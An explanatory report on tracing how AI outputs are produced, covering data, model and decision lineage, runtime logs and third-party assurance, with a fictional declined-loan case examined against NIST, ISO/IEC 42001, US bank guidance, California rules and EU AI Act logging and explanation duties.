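# Tracing how an AI output was produced: lineage, runtime records and third-party assurance

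## Lineage, runtime evidence and assurance: the basic ideas

An AI output may be a text, a score or an action such as a payment. Tracing it means using records to work out how it was produced: which data went in, which model processed them, what instructions the model had, which other software took part and who approved the result. Organisations that use AI face these questions from customers, regulators, courts and the people their decisions affect.

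Lineage is the recorded chain from an output back to the data, model, configuration and people that produced it. Much of that chain depends on runtime evidence, the records a system makes while it runs, showing what it received, produced and did, and on whose authority. Assurance evidence is a report or certificate from outside the organisation about its controls or a system's qualities, for a stated scope and period. A control is a measure meant to reduce or limit a risk, such as a required human review. A company can have plenty of either runtime or assurance evidence and very little of the other. For example, a lender with a clean audit report may still be unable to find out which version of a model processed one customer's payslip.

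### A declined loan

A fictional consumer lender that handles 2,000 loan applications a day illustrates these terms. A language model running on an outside supplier's computers extracts the income figures from each applicant's payslips. An AI agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, fetches the applicant's credit file from a credit bureau. A model that the lender built in-house then computes a score, and a loan officer must review every decline.

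Each application produces 12 events. An event is one recorded occurrence, such as the call to the language model, the arrival of the credit file or the officer's decision. The agent's request to the bureau is a tool call, meaning a request by an AI agent that makes other software do something. All the events of one application, in order and under a shared identifier, form a trace.

The lender declines an applicant, who contests the decision seven months later. By then, at 24,000 events a day, the lender has accumulated about five million more events if it works every day. The dispute depends on 12 events, and the lender does not yet know whether the decline was right.

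EU law treats this use of AI as high-risk. *Essential Services*, a page of European Commission guidance on the EU's AI Act, lists as in scope a system that scores a person's creditworthiness from payment behaviour and income to support a consumer credit decision. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, the Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. The case assumes they are in force.

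### Why the question is hard to answer

The decline has many possible causes, which an outsider cannot tell apart. The income figure depends on the payslip, the lender's instructions to the language model and the model itself. The score depends on that figure, the credit file and the data used to train the in-house model. The officer may have looked at all of this or only at the score. An error at any step passes to the next as an ordinary number, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

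The supplier can also change the language model without the lender changing anything. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had four hosted language models act as venture investors in September 2025 and measured how much each favoured founders from elite universities. A year later, the suppliers had retired two of the models, and a hosting platform had withdrawn another from the access route used in the study. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and its preference for elite graduates had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. In October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the switch in a changelog but not in the model's responses, so a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

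Facchini's own records were also incomplete, because in 2025 the software that made the calls did not store which model had answered. Facchini inferred the model from the program code and the suppliers' billing records. For GPT-4.1, Facchini had only the code, because OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. The prompt files survived and were byte-for-byte identical in both years, so a changed prompt cannot explain the shift in GPT-4.1's behaviour. The cause remains open. Facchini suggests that OpenAI changed how it served the model, but presents this only as an interpretation.

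Agents add steps that ordinary logs record poorly. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. The company needs to know what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. If the log shows that the agent queried a database but omits the terms of the query and the data that came back, an investigator can reconstruct almost nothing beyond the fact that a query took place.

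Even with a complete transcript, tracing a language model's reply to its sources takes further work. Conventional data lineage tracks files and tables, while a reply may draw on sentences from many documents at once. *LMLineage* (2026) states that when an agent misbehaves, its operators cannot tell which input sentences caused which output sentences. It proposes a separate program that finds the closest-matching passage in the input documents for each output sentence. The match gives an investigator somewhere to start reading, but it is less reliable as evidence of cause, since a model can echo one document while relying on another.

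### Data, model and decision lineage

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of one item, such as a dataset or a model file. Lineage links these records into a chain, and its name depends on where the chain starts.

Data lineage starts with a piece of data and traces it back to its source. In the loan case, it traces the income figure back through the language model's reply to the payslip the applicant uploaded. It also covers the thousands of past loans the in-house model learned from, including where that data came from and what the lender removed or corrected before training.

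Model lineage covers the model that ran, its version and settings, the data it was trained on and any earlier model it was derived from. The lender can document all of this for its own scoring model. For the hosted language model, it may have little more than a name, which Facchini's results show guarantees little.

Decision lineage starts from what the organisation did. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define "decision–action lineage" as the auditable chain from source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. They present this as their own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy, but its distinction between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution is useful in any dispute. In the loan case, the score is a prediction. A proposal to decline, based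 on the score, is a recommendation. The officer's confirmation is the decision, and the letter to the applicant is its execution. A log that holds only the score and the letter has no record of the step at which a person was supposed to exercise judgement.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) gives a manufacturing example in which an agent makes a decision for each layer of a printed object. A query traces the decision for one layer back to the tool that generated it, then to the tool's inputs, and finally through a physics model to the original sensor readings. Those inputs include the agent's decision for the previous layer. Lineage can therefore pass through the agent's own earlier outputs, which an investigator would miss by checking only the outside data. If a decision looks odd, another query retrieves the exact prompt and response behind it.

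### What happened, and why

According to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (2023), the US standards institute, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. Runtime evidence concerns what happened.

That covers much of the loan dispute. With adequate records, the lender can check whether the credit file belonged to the right person, whether the income figure matched the payslip, which version of the scoring model ran, and whether an officer reviewed the case before the letter went out. If one of these checks fails, the lender can reopen the decision without understanding how a language model works internally. Even if they all pass, the decision to decline the loan may still be unfair or mistaken. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate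 or fair.

A transcript seldom shows what caused a model to give one answer rather than another. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats explanations as claims to test by experiment. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model put the range at 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. The names had misled the model, which a reader of the original transcript might have guessed but could not have proved. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI predictor foresee the effect of such edits better than the transcript alone did.

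Tests of this kind and replay both need the original model. Replay means running the same input through the same configuration again to see whether the output recurs. Seven months after the decline, the lender may find that the supplier has retired or altered the language model. The records the lender made at the time are then the only direct evidence of what the model did, and some explanations can no longer be tested.

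Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this problem. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four language models predict loan repayment and two other financial outcomes. They asked each model whether a given input would raise, lower or not change the prediction, and compared the replies with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. On the loan data, the models' replies agreed with the measured direction for between 3 and 8 of 12 inputs, where blind guessing would get about 4. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models were small and are now well out of date. The questions also concerned inputs in general, not the reasons for a single prediction. Still, a model's stated reason is itself an output, so the lender should file it as a record of what the model wrote, not as a finding about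 why the applicant got a low score.

Some official guidance uses the word "explanation" more broadly. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), includes a "data explanation" (which data a particular decision used) and a "responsibility explanation" (who was involved, and whom to contact for a human review). Good records can supply nearly all of both. The "rationale explanation" (the reasons that led to the decision) also requires testing or a model simple enough to inspect.

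Assurance evidence concerns whether a process works as designed. An auditor might examine the lender's rule that an officer reviews every decline, test a sample of cases, and report that the rule operated as designed over the year. This gives a regulator or an investor reason to trust the process, but it does not establish that an officer reviewed this applicant's file, which may not have been in the sample. The report can also become outdated. Facchini calls an audit result for a hosted model "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", where the provider is the model's supplier.

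### Who holds what

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal use. Putting a system into service includes first use by the organisation that built it, so the lender is both provider and deployer of its scoring system. Under the Act, the company behind the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, so "model supplier" is a clearer name for it here.

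| Party | In the loan case | What it typically holds | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The company that hosts the language model | Training records; details of the version and settings behind each call, for as long as it keeps them | Knowledge of what the lender did with the reply |
| Provider of the system | The lender, as builder of the scoring system | Design documents, training data and test results for the score | The language model's training data and internal changes |
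| Deployer | The lender, as user of the system | The trace: inputs, replies, score and officer's decision | Proof of what happened inside the supplier's service |
| Auditor | An outside firm that examines the lender's controls | Its report, and the samples it tested | Most individual cases |
| Person affected | The applicant | The payslips and the decline letter | Nearly everything in between |

The credit bureau is also relevant, since its own logs may show which file it returned. Responsibility can run through all these parties. Nian and colleagues describe it as a chain from a user to an agent, then to a tool and an outside service, sometimes with a human approval along the way. A log often records only the last link. If the lender's log shows that the agent requested a credit file, but not which application prompted the request, nobody can later confirm that the file was the right one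 to fetch.

The applicant holds the least evidence and depends on the lender for the rest. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to explanation, which lets the applicant obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

An accurate explanation may still fail to help the person who receives it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain denials under fixed rules, among them the US rules for public housing. One family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred it from admission. The model's explanation included only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home. Where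 several rules applied at once, 37 per cent of the explanations that gave one true reason in full had this defect. The frontier models did much better, naming facts whose change could reverse the outcome in 92 to 99 per cent of such denials. These rates do not transfer to the loan case, because a credit score works differently from a list of rules. But a loan applicant has much the same interest in learning whether the lender made a mistake and, if it did not, what would have to change before a new application could succeed.

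## What US and international frameworks ask to be recorded

The lender in the loan case holds most of the trace, provided it chose to make the records. US and international frameworks mostly leave that choice to the organisation. They call for an inventory, named responsible people and system monitoring, but very few specify what a record of one output must contain. None of them governs this loan, which falls under EU law, but the lender may still follow some by choice or because a business partner's contract requires it.

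### The NIST framework, function by function

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that sets out what to do, has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is worded as an outcome, such as "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". NIST states that the actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may apply only the ones that suit it. About half of the subcategories contain some form of the word "document", and none contains the word "log". The framework does not specify a log format, a list of fields or a retention period. Matching a subcategory to a particular record therefore requires interpretation, and the records suggested here for the lender are only examples.

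Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems. A spreadsheet would do, listing the owner, purpose, supplier and version of the language model that reads payslips, the agent and the scoring model. Govern 2.1 and 3.2 call for defined roles, including who oversees the AI. A written procedure naming the loan officers who review declines would meet the oversight part of both. Govern 6.1 covers policies on third-party software and data, and Govern 6.2 covers plans for the failure of a high-risk third-party system. The useful records here are the contract with the model supplier, the supplier's notices of model changes, and a plan for reading payslips by hand if the service goes down. Govern 1.7, on retiring systems safely, also matters for tracing. The lender's procedure could require staff to archive an old scoring model and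 its settings before they switch it off.

The Map function asks organizations to describe a system and its setting. NIST observes that the people in charge of one part of an AI system often cannot see or control the rest. Map 4.1 and 4.2 extend the documentation to every component, including third-party ones. A component list giving the risks and internal controls for each would meet both. Map 2.2 covers the limits of what the system knows and how people will use and oversee its output. For this, the lender's record might be a page telling officers which kinds of payslip the language model reads badly.

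Map 3.5 requires the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. The lender can meet it by writing down that an officer reviews every decline and by checking from time to time that the process works. The lender does not need a record that an officer opened this applicant's file.

The Measure function covers testing and monitoring. Under Measure 2.1 the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools, and under Measure 2.9 it explains, validates and documents the model. A dated validation report on the scoring model would satisfy both if the lender kept the test data with it. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring of the system and its components in production, and Measure 3.1 for documented ways of tracking risks over time. These two come closest to runtime evidence, but a monthly chart of how often the language model's income figures fail a spot check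 could satisfy Measure 2.4. That chart might show that errors are rare without showing whether this applicant's figure was wrong. Measure 3.3 is more useful to the applicant because it requires a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. The lender would record the complaint and its result under the original application's number.

Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found. Manage 3.1 and 3.2 require regular monitoring of third-party resources and pre-trained models. For a hosted model, the lender could store the model name returned with each reply and rerun a fixed set of test payslips every month. The tests would be needed because Facchini found that GPT-4.1's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that includes appeals, overrides, incident response and change management, and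 Manage 4.3 calls for incidents and errors to be tracked and documented. A dated change log, a register of cases where officers overrode the system and a file on each incident would cover most of this.

Version 1.0 remained the published text in July 2026, when a notice on NIST's site stated that a revision was in progress.

### Provenance in the generative AI profile

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI (AI 600-1), which attaches suggested actions to the framework's subcategories and is much more specific about provenance than the framework itself. Under Govern 1.2, it suggests policies for documenting the provenance of training data and generated data, while allowing for developers' interest in keeping their training methods private. Under Govern 1.6, it lists items to consider for each inventory entry, including the data's source and version, known issues, human oversight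 roles, and the underlying foundation model with its version and means of access. If the lender had followed this advice, it would at least have a record of which hosted model it believed it was using at the time of the decline.

Other suggested actions involve third parties. Under Govern 6.1, the profile suggests using contracts to specify what provenance information a supplier must provide, and recording changes that third parties make to content, with sources and timestamps. Under Manage 3.2, it suggests documenting a pre-trained model's training data, architecture and training process, along with any later fine-tuning. A customer of a hosted model can seldom document much of this, and the supplier may treat it as a trade secret.

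An action under Measure 2.8 is the closest the profile comes to a record of a single output. It suggests tools that document each time content is generated, modified or shared, to give it a tamper-proof history. NIST wrote much of the profile's material on provenance with synthetic images, audio and text in mind, out of concern that the public will mistake them for something else. But the action also fits the income figure in the loan case, which a language model generated and other software passed on. Applied strictly, it would give the lender an entry for the model's reply and another for each later change to the figure. The profile is voluntary, like the framework it supplements.

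### The unfinished security overlays

NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. US federal agencies must apply controls from it, while private companies may use it voluntarily. Its logging requirements are more specific than those in the AI framework. Control AU-3 requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. For systems whose failure would do the most damage, an enhancement to control AU-12 requires agencies to combine records from different components into one trail with aligned timestamps.

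AU-3 would cover the officer's click on "decline" and the agent's request for a credit file. The control was written for information systems in general, so it does not mention prompts, model versions or the documents an agent read before acting. A log could meet AU-3 and record nothing about the model's reply except that the call succeeded.

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust existing controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and security controls for AI developers. At least three of them would apply to the loan case. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write that in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

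NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026, with comments due by mid-February. At the start of December 2026, the project page still listed no initial public draft of any overlay. An organisation that wants to use SP 800-53 for AI logs today has to adapt the controls itself.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, so customers can require certification before doing business with it. A similar demand is harder to make with the NIST framework.

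Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls. The organisation compares its own measures with this list and writes a statement of applicability, giving its reasons for including or leaving out each control. A certified lender could in principle have left out the control on event logs, if the certifier accepted its justification. Anyone relying on the certificate for evidence about logging would need to read that statement first.

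The event log control, A.6.2.8, requires the organisation to decide in which phases of a system's life it will keep logs, including at least the period when the system is in use. Guidance in Annex B suggests what the logs can contain: the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and any outputs outside the intended range. On retention, it refers to the system's intended use, the organisation's policy and any legal duty.

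Two of those suggestions would help the lender a great deal, since any check of the income figure would start from a dated entry with the payslip attached. The suggestion about outputs is weaker because a misread income usually looks ordinary, so a log of only out-of-range outputs would omit it. The lender would do better to keep every reply.

Control A.7.5 requires a documented process for recording the provenance of the data used in AI systems, over the life of both the data and the system. According to the guidance, a provenance record can cover the data's creation, updates, transformations, validation and transfer between parties. For the scoring model, the lender would need to be able to say where the past loan data came from and who altered it before training. The lender meets the control by having and following a process, and can choose the level of detail.

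Control A.6.2.7 requires the organisation to work out what technical documentation users, partners, supervisory authorities and other groups each need, and to supply it in a suitable form. A loan officer and a regulator would get different documents about the same model. Control A.10.3 requires a process for checking that suppliers' products and services fit the organisation's own approach to responsible AI. This gives the lender a reason to ask its model supplier for version information, but the lender's certificate does not oblige the supplier, which may not be certified itself, to provide it.

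### US bank supervisors: new guidance with less force

SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011, was the main US supervisory text on models in banking for 15 years. Banks were expected to keep an inventory describing each model's purpose, actual use and restrictions, and when staff last updated the model. The letter also recommended listing the sources of the model's inputs, the people responsible and the dates of validation. Documentation was to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked. SR 11-7 was only guidance, but banks widely treated it as a standard that examiners would apply.

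The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the FDIC, which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance keeps the main topics but drops much of the detail. Under it, an effective inventory holds "sufficient information to understand model risks", and adequate documentation helps with continuity, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing faulty models. The agencies accept that a bank may never see the code, data or method behind a vendor's model, but they still describe it as sound practice to understand the model's design and development data and to monitor its results.

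The new guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and a handbook on model risk.

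The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are new and changing fast. If the lender were a large US bank, the guidance would cover the scoring model, which is a statistical model, but not the language model or the agent. A simple fixed rule that turned low scores into proposed declines would also be out of scope, because the guidance excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. The bank would therefore have guidance on documenting the score but not the income figure used to calculate it.

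In November 2026 the OCC (2026) filled part of that gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI and expressly covers credit decisions. It has 16 components and treats one of them, "Documentation & Auditability", as a source of evidence that controls continue to work. It ties the strength of controls more to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

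Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the records a bank may keep. Before deployment and after any material change, the bank may document who or what can invoke an agent, which data and systems the agent can reach, and what actions it can take. Data governance may cover lineage and retention, including data that the AI creates through prompts, outputs and logs. These records come much closer to the 12 events of the loan case than the April guidance does. But the summary uses "may" throughout, and Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and no new expectations for banks. Its practical effect will depend on what examiners ask for.

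*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors had published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, so many smaller institutions may face these questions before the federal ones.

For a declined consumer loan in the United States, the firmer duty comes from an older credit rule that applies regardless of the technology used. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice of the decision for 25 months after that notice. The income figure and the credit file would fall within this description, but it is less certain that the prompt and the model version would.

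### California's four-year rule for employers

California has a binding rule that explicitly covers automated decisions, though it applies to employment, not lending. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years after the record was made or the personnel action it concerns took place, whichever is later. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. State law had already set a four-year period for personnel records in general in 2022, and the newer regulations made clear that this includes data from automated systems.

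The definition covers the data that goes into an automated decision system, the data that comes out, and any data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. A tool that only helps a person decide also counts as such a system. If the lender used an AI system to rank job applicants in California, it would have to keep the applications, the rankings and any company data used to tune the tool.

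The rule requires employers to preserve records they create or receive, which is narrower than a duty to record. If the hiring software never stored the model version or the prompt, there is no record of them to preserve, and the regulations don't list technical fields that the software must capture. An employer may also receive only a ranking while the vendor holds the data that produced it, so a careful employer would write the four-year retention period into the vendor's contract.

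### What practitioners report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) examines how well organisations can meet even these loose requirements. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, and on a review of 87 papers. The workshops included attendees from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from companies and universities. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by topic and type of problem. The literature review started with 23 papers, and the researchers found the rest by following citations and attendees' suggestions.

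One problem attendees described was logging across distributed infrastructure, where the parts of a system run on separate machines and each keeps its own records. Biswas, in one of the reviewed papers, adds that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant. The loan application has the same problem on a small scale, because its events are spread across the lender's servers, the model supplier's service, the credit bureau and the officer's software, and their clocks may not agree.

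Missing information from suppliers came up more often and in more forms. Attendees said they could not see what outside applications did with their data, and spoke of an "information asymmetry in monitoring". Developers, in turn, do not know how customers use a foundation model unless someone downstream monitors the use and tells them. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also block disclosure. Staff may also use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves no trace in their employer's records.

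Attendees also complained of a lack of standards, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". NIST's own framework does not specify this. That flexibility lets a hospital and a lender use the same text, but it also means two organisations can both follow Measure 2.4 and produce records that nobody can compare.

These findings show that the problems exist, but not how common they are. The quotations come from notes, the speakers are anonymous, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably have more trouble with it, or think about it more, than most. The passage on fragmented logging is short and is based on the attendees' remarks and a handful of papers. Operational monitoring, the category it belongs to, drew relatively few comments in both the workshops and the literature. The workshops took place in spring 2025, when agents were less common than they are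 now. More agents would mean more separate logs to link, so the difficulty has probably grown.

### Requirements, records and binding force

| Requirement | Record | Who holds it | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework: Govern 1.6, Map 4.1 and 4.2 | Inventory of AI systems; list of components with risks and controls | The organisation using the AI | Voluntary |
| NIST framework: Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1 and 4.3 | Monitoring results, appeals, overrides, changes and incidents | The organisation using the AI | Voluntary |
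| NIST generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Origin of training and generated data; foundation model and version | The organisation; the model supplier for its own training data | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-53: control AU-3 | Type, time, place, source, outcome and identities for each logged event | The operator of the system | Mandatory for US federal systems, otherwise voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001: A.6.2.7, A.6.2.8 and A.7.5 | Technical documentation; event logs at least during use; data provenance | The certified organisation | Needed for certification unless left out with reasons; a contract can require it |
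| US model risk guidance of April 2026 | Model inventory, documentation, validation and monitoring reports | The bank; the vendor for proprietary details | Not enforceable in itself; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC examiner framework of November 2026 | An agent's permissions, data lineage and oversight arrangements | The bank | Guides examiners; sets no requirements for banks |
| California employment regulations | Inputs, outputs and customisation data of automated decision systems, for four years | The employer | Law |

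The EU AI Act, which does govern the loan, goes further by making logging a legal duty. Under the texts in the table, the lender would have to settle most practical questions itself, including whether to store the language model's whole reply or only the income figure, whether to record the supplier's model version with each call, and how long to keep these records. It would also have to negotiate access to the supplier's logs before any dispute, because they may no longer exist by the seventh month.

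None of these texts expressly requires the 12 events of one application to share an identifier. SP 800-53 requires aligned clocks for the most critical federal systems, but even these would not replace a shared identifier. At 2,000 applications a day, a new one arrives every 43 seconds on average, and an officer's review can easily take longer than that. Several applications are therefore open at any moment, and timestamps alone cannot show which credit file belonged to which applicant.

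## What the EU AI Act requires in logs and documentation

The EU AI Act divides the logging duties for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The provider must make the system able to log and must document how it works. The deployer must monitor the system in use. Each must keep the logs it controls. The lender is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

### Article 12, clause by clause

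artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page reproduces the text, which has three paragraphs. The first requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. A log that staff fill in by hand would not be enough, and neither would logging that stops after a trial period. This is a requirement about design. The duty to keep the resulting logs comes from Articles 19 and 26.

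The second paragraph ties the level of traceability to the system's intended purpose. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for three things:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change after launch that affects its compliance or alters its purpose;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after launch, under Article 72;
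- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation, under Article 26.

For the lender, recording the language model's version with each call would serve the first purpose, because it could reveal that the supplier had switched models. Recording officers' corrections to income figures would serve the second, and recording failed requests for credit files would serve the third. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests that a log of each model run and its context can serve all three. It also suggests recording dataset versions and a unique identifier for each training run, so that engineers can trace a fault back to the data.

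All three purposes concern how the system behaves over time, and reconstructing one person's case is not among them. If the lender logged only the time, score and model version for each application, it could argue that it had met Article 12, but it could not show which payslip the language model had read.

The third paragraph is much more specific, but it covers only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The log must record at least the date and time each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

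The Act has no such list of fields for any other high-risk system. A similar list for lending might include the time of the application, the credit file, the payslip and the name of the officer who reviewed the decline. Those four fields would settle much of the applicant's dispute, but the lender has to decide whether to record them.

The lender also has to decide where its high-risk system begins. If it counts only the scoring model, the log can start with the income figure and leave out the language model's processing of the payslip. If it also counts the language model and the agent as components, Article 12 covers their events too. Article 12 does not settle which interpretation is right, but the wider one is safer because all three serve the same credit assessment.

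*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight, which such logs do not capture. That is a demanding reading of the law. Article 12 requires the names of the people involved only for biometric identification, which suggests that the legislators did not intend this as a general rule. The argument is still sound as practical advice, because the lender's main safeguard is a human review.

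### Technical documentation and monitoring after launch

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes into service and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, several of which bear directly on lineage:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions;
- the other software, including AI systems, that it interacts with;
- any third-party pre-trained models, and how the provider used or modified them;
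- the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- changes to the system over its life.

Tracing a credit score takes both the log and the technical documentation. A log entry might show that version 3 of the scoring model produced an applicant's score. The technical documentation should then show which loans version 3 was trained on and how well it performed in tests, but it contains nothing about individual applications. The provider of a credit scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the documentation before launch.

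The lender depends on the supplier for the parts about the language model. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose components it uses, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, names AI models in this clause and makes breaches of it punishable by fines. The clause does not mention logs, so the lender would have to argue that, to comply, it needs the model version with each reply, advance notice of changes and access to the supplier's call records.

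Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Deployers may supply some of the data. The lender is both provider and deployer, so it can use its officers' corrections in this monitoring. Several corrections of the same kind could show that the language model misreads a particular payslip format. The lender could then look for earlier applicants whose payslips had that format, if it still had their records.

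### The deployer's duties and the retention periods

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Article 26 does not expressly require a record showing that an officer opened a particular file.

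The Act sets separate retention periods for documents and logs.

| Record | Who must keep it | Period | Rule for financial institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity | Provider (Article 18) | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | Keep the technical documentation with the records required by EU financial services law |
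| Automatically generated logs under the provider's control | Provider (Article 19) | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise | Keep the logs with the records required by EU financial services law |
| Automatically generated logs under the deployer's control | Deployer (Article 26) | Same as for the provider | Same as for the provider |

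If the lender deleted its logs at the six-month minimum, the 12 events would be gone a month before the applicant's complaint arrived. If the system went into service in January 2028, the lender would have to keep the technical documentation until January 2038. It could then have a full account of how it built the scoring model without any record of what the model did with this application.

Six months is the minimum retention period for logs, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. A lender that chose six months would have difficulty defending the choice, because it can expect some complaints about credit decisions to arrive later. However, the Act gives no higher figure, and data protection law limits how long the lender may keep personal data.

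The last column of the table applies to financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law. A bank clearly qualifies, but a non-bank lender would have to check. The Act sets no separate retention period for these institutions, which keep the logs as part of their existing records under financial law, for as long as that law requires. This could help the applicant, because lenders often have to keep loan files for years. A qualifying institution also meets the Article 26 monitoring duty by following its existing governance rules.

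Both log-keeping duties apply only to logs under the lender's control, which excludes the model supplier's call records and the credit bureau's logs. The lender therefore needs either a contractual right to those records or its own copy of every request and reply.

Authorities can ask the provider for the logs. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces equality law can also obtain information through the market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance with the Act. The Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but no right to see the logs.

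### The applicant's explanation and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For credit decisions, other EU law often applies instead.

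Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not. A later dispute over enforcing that ruling reached the Court of Justice.

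The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's personal data to reach the result. The customer must be able to understand which data the company used and how. Handing over a complex formula or algorithm does not meet this standard. The Court said it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data.

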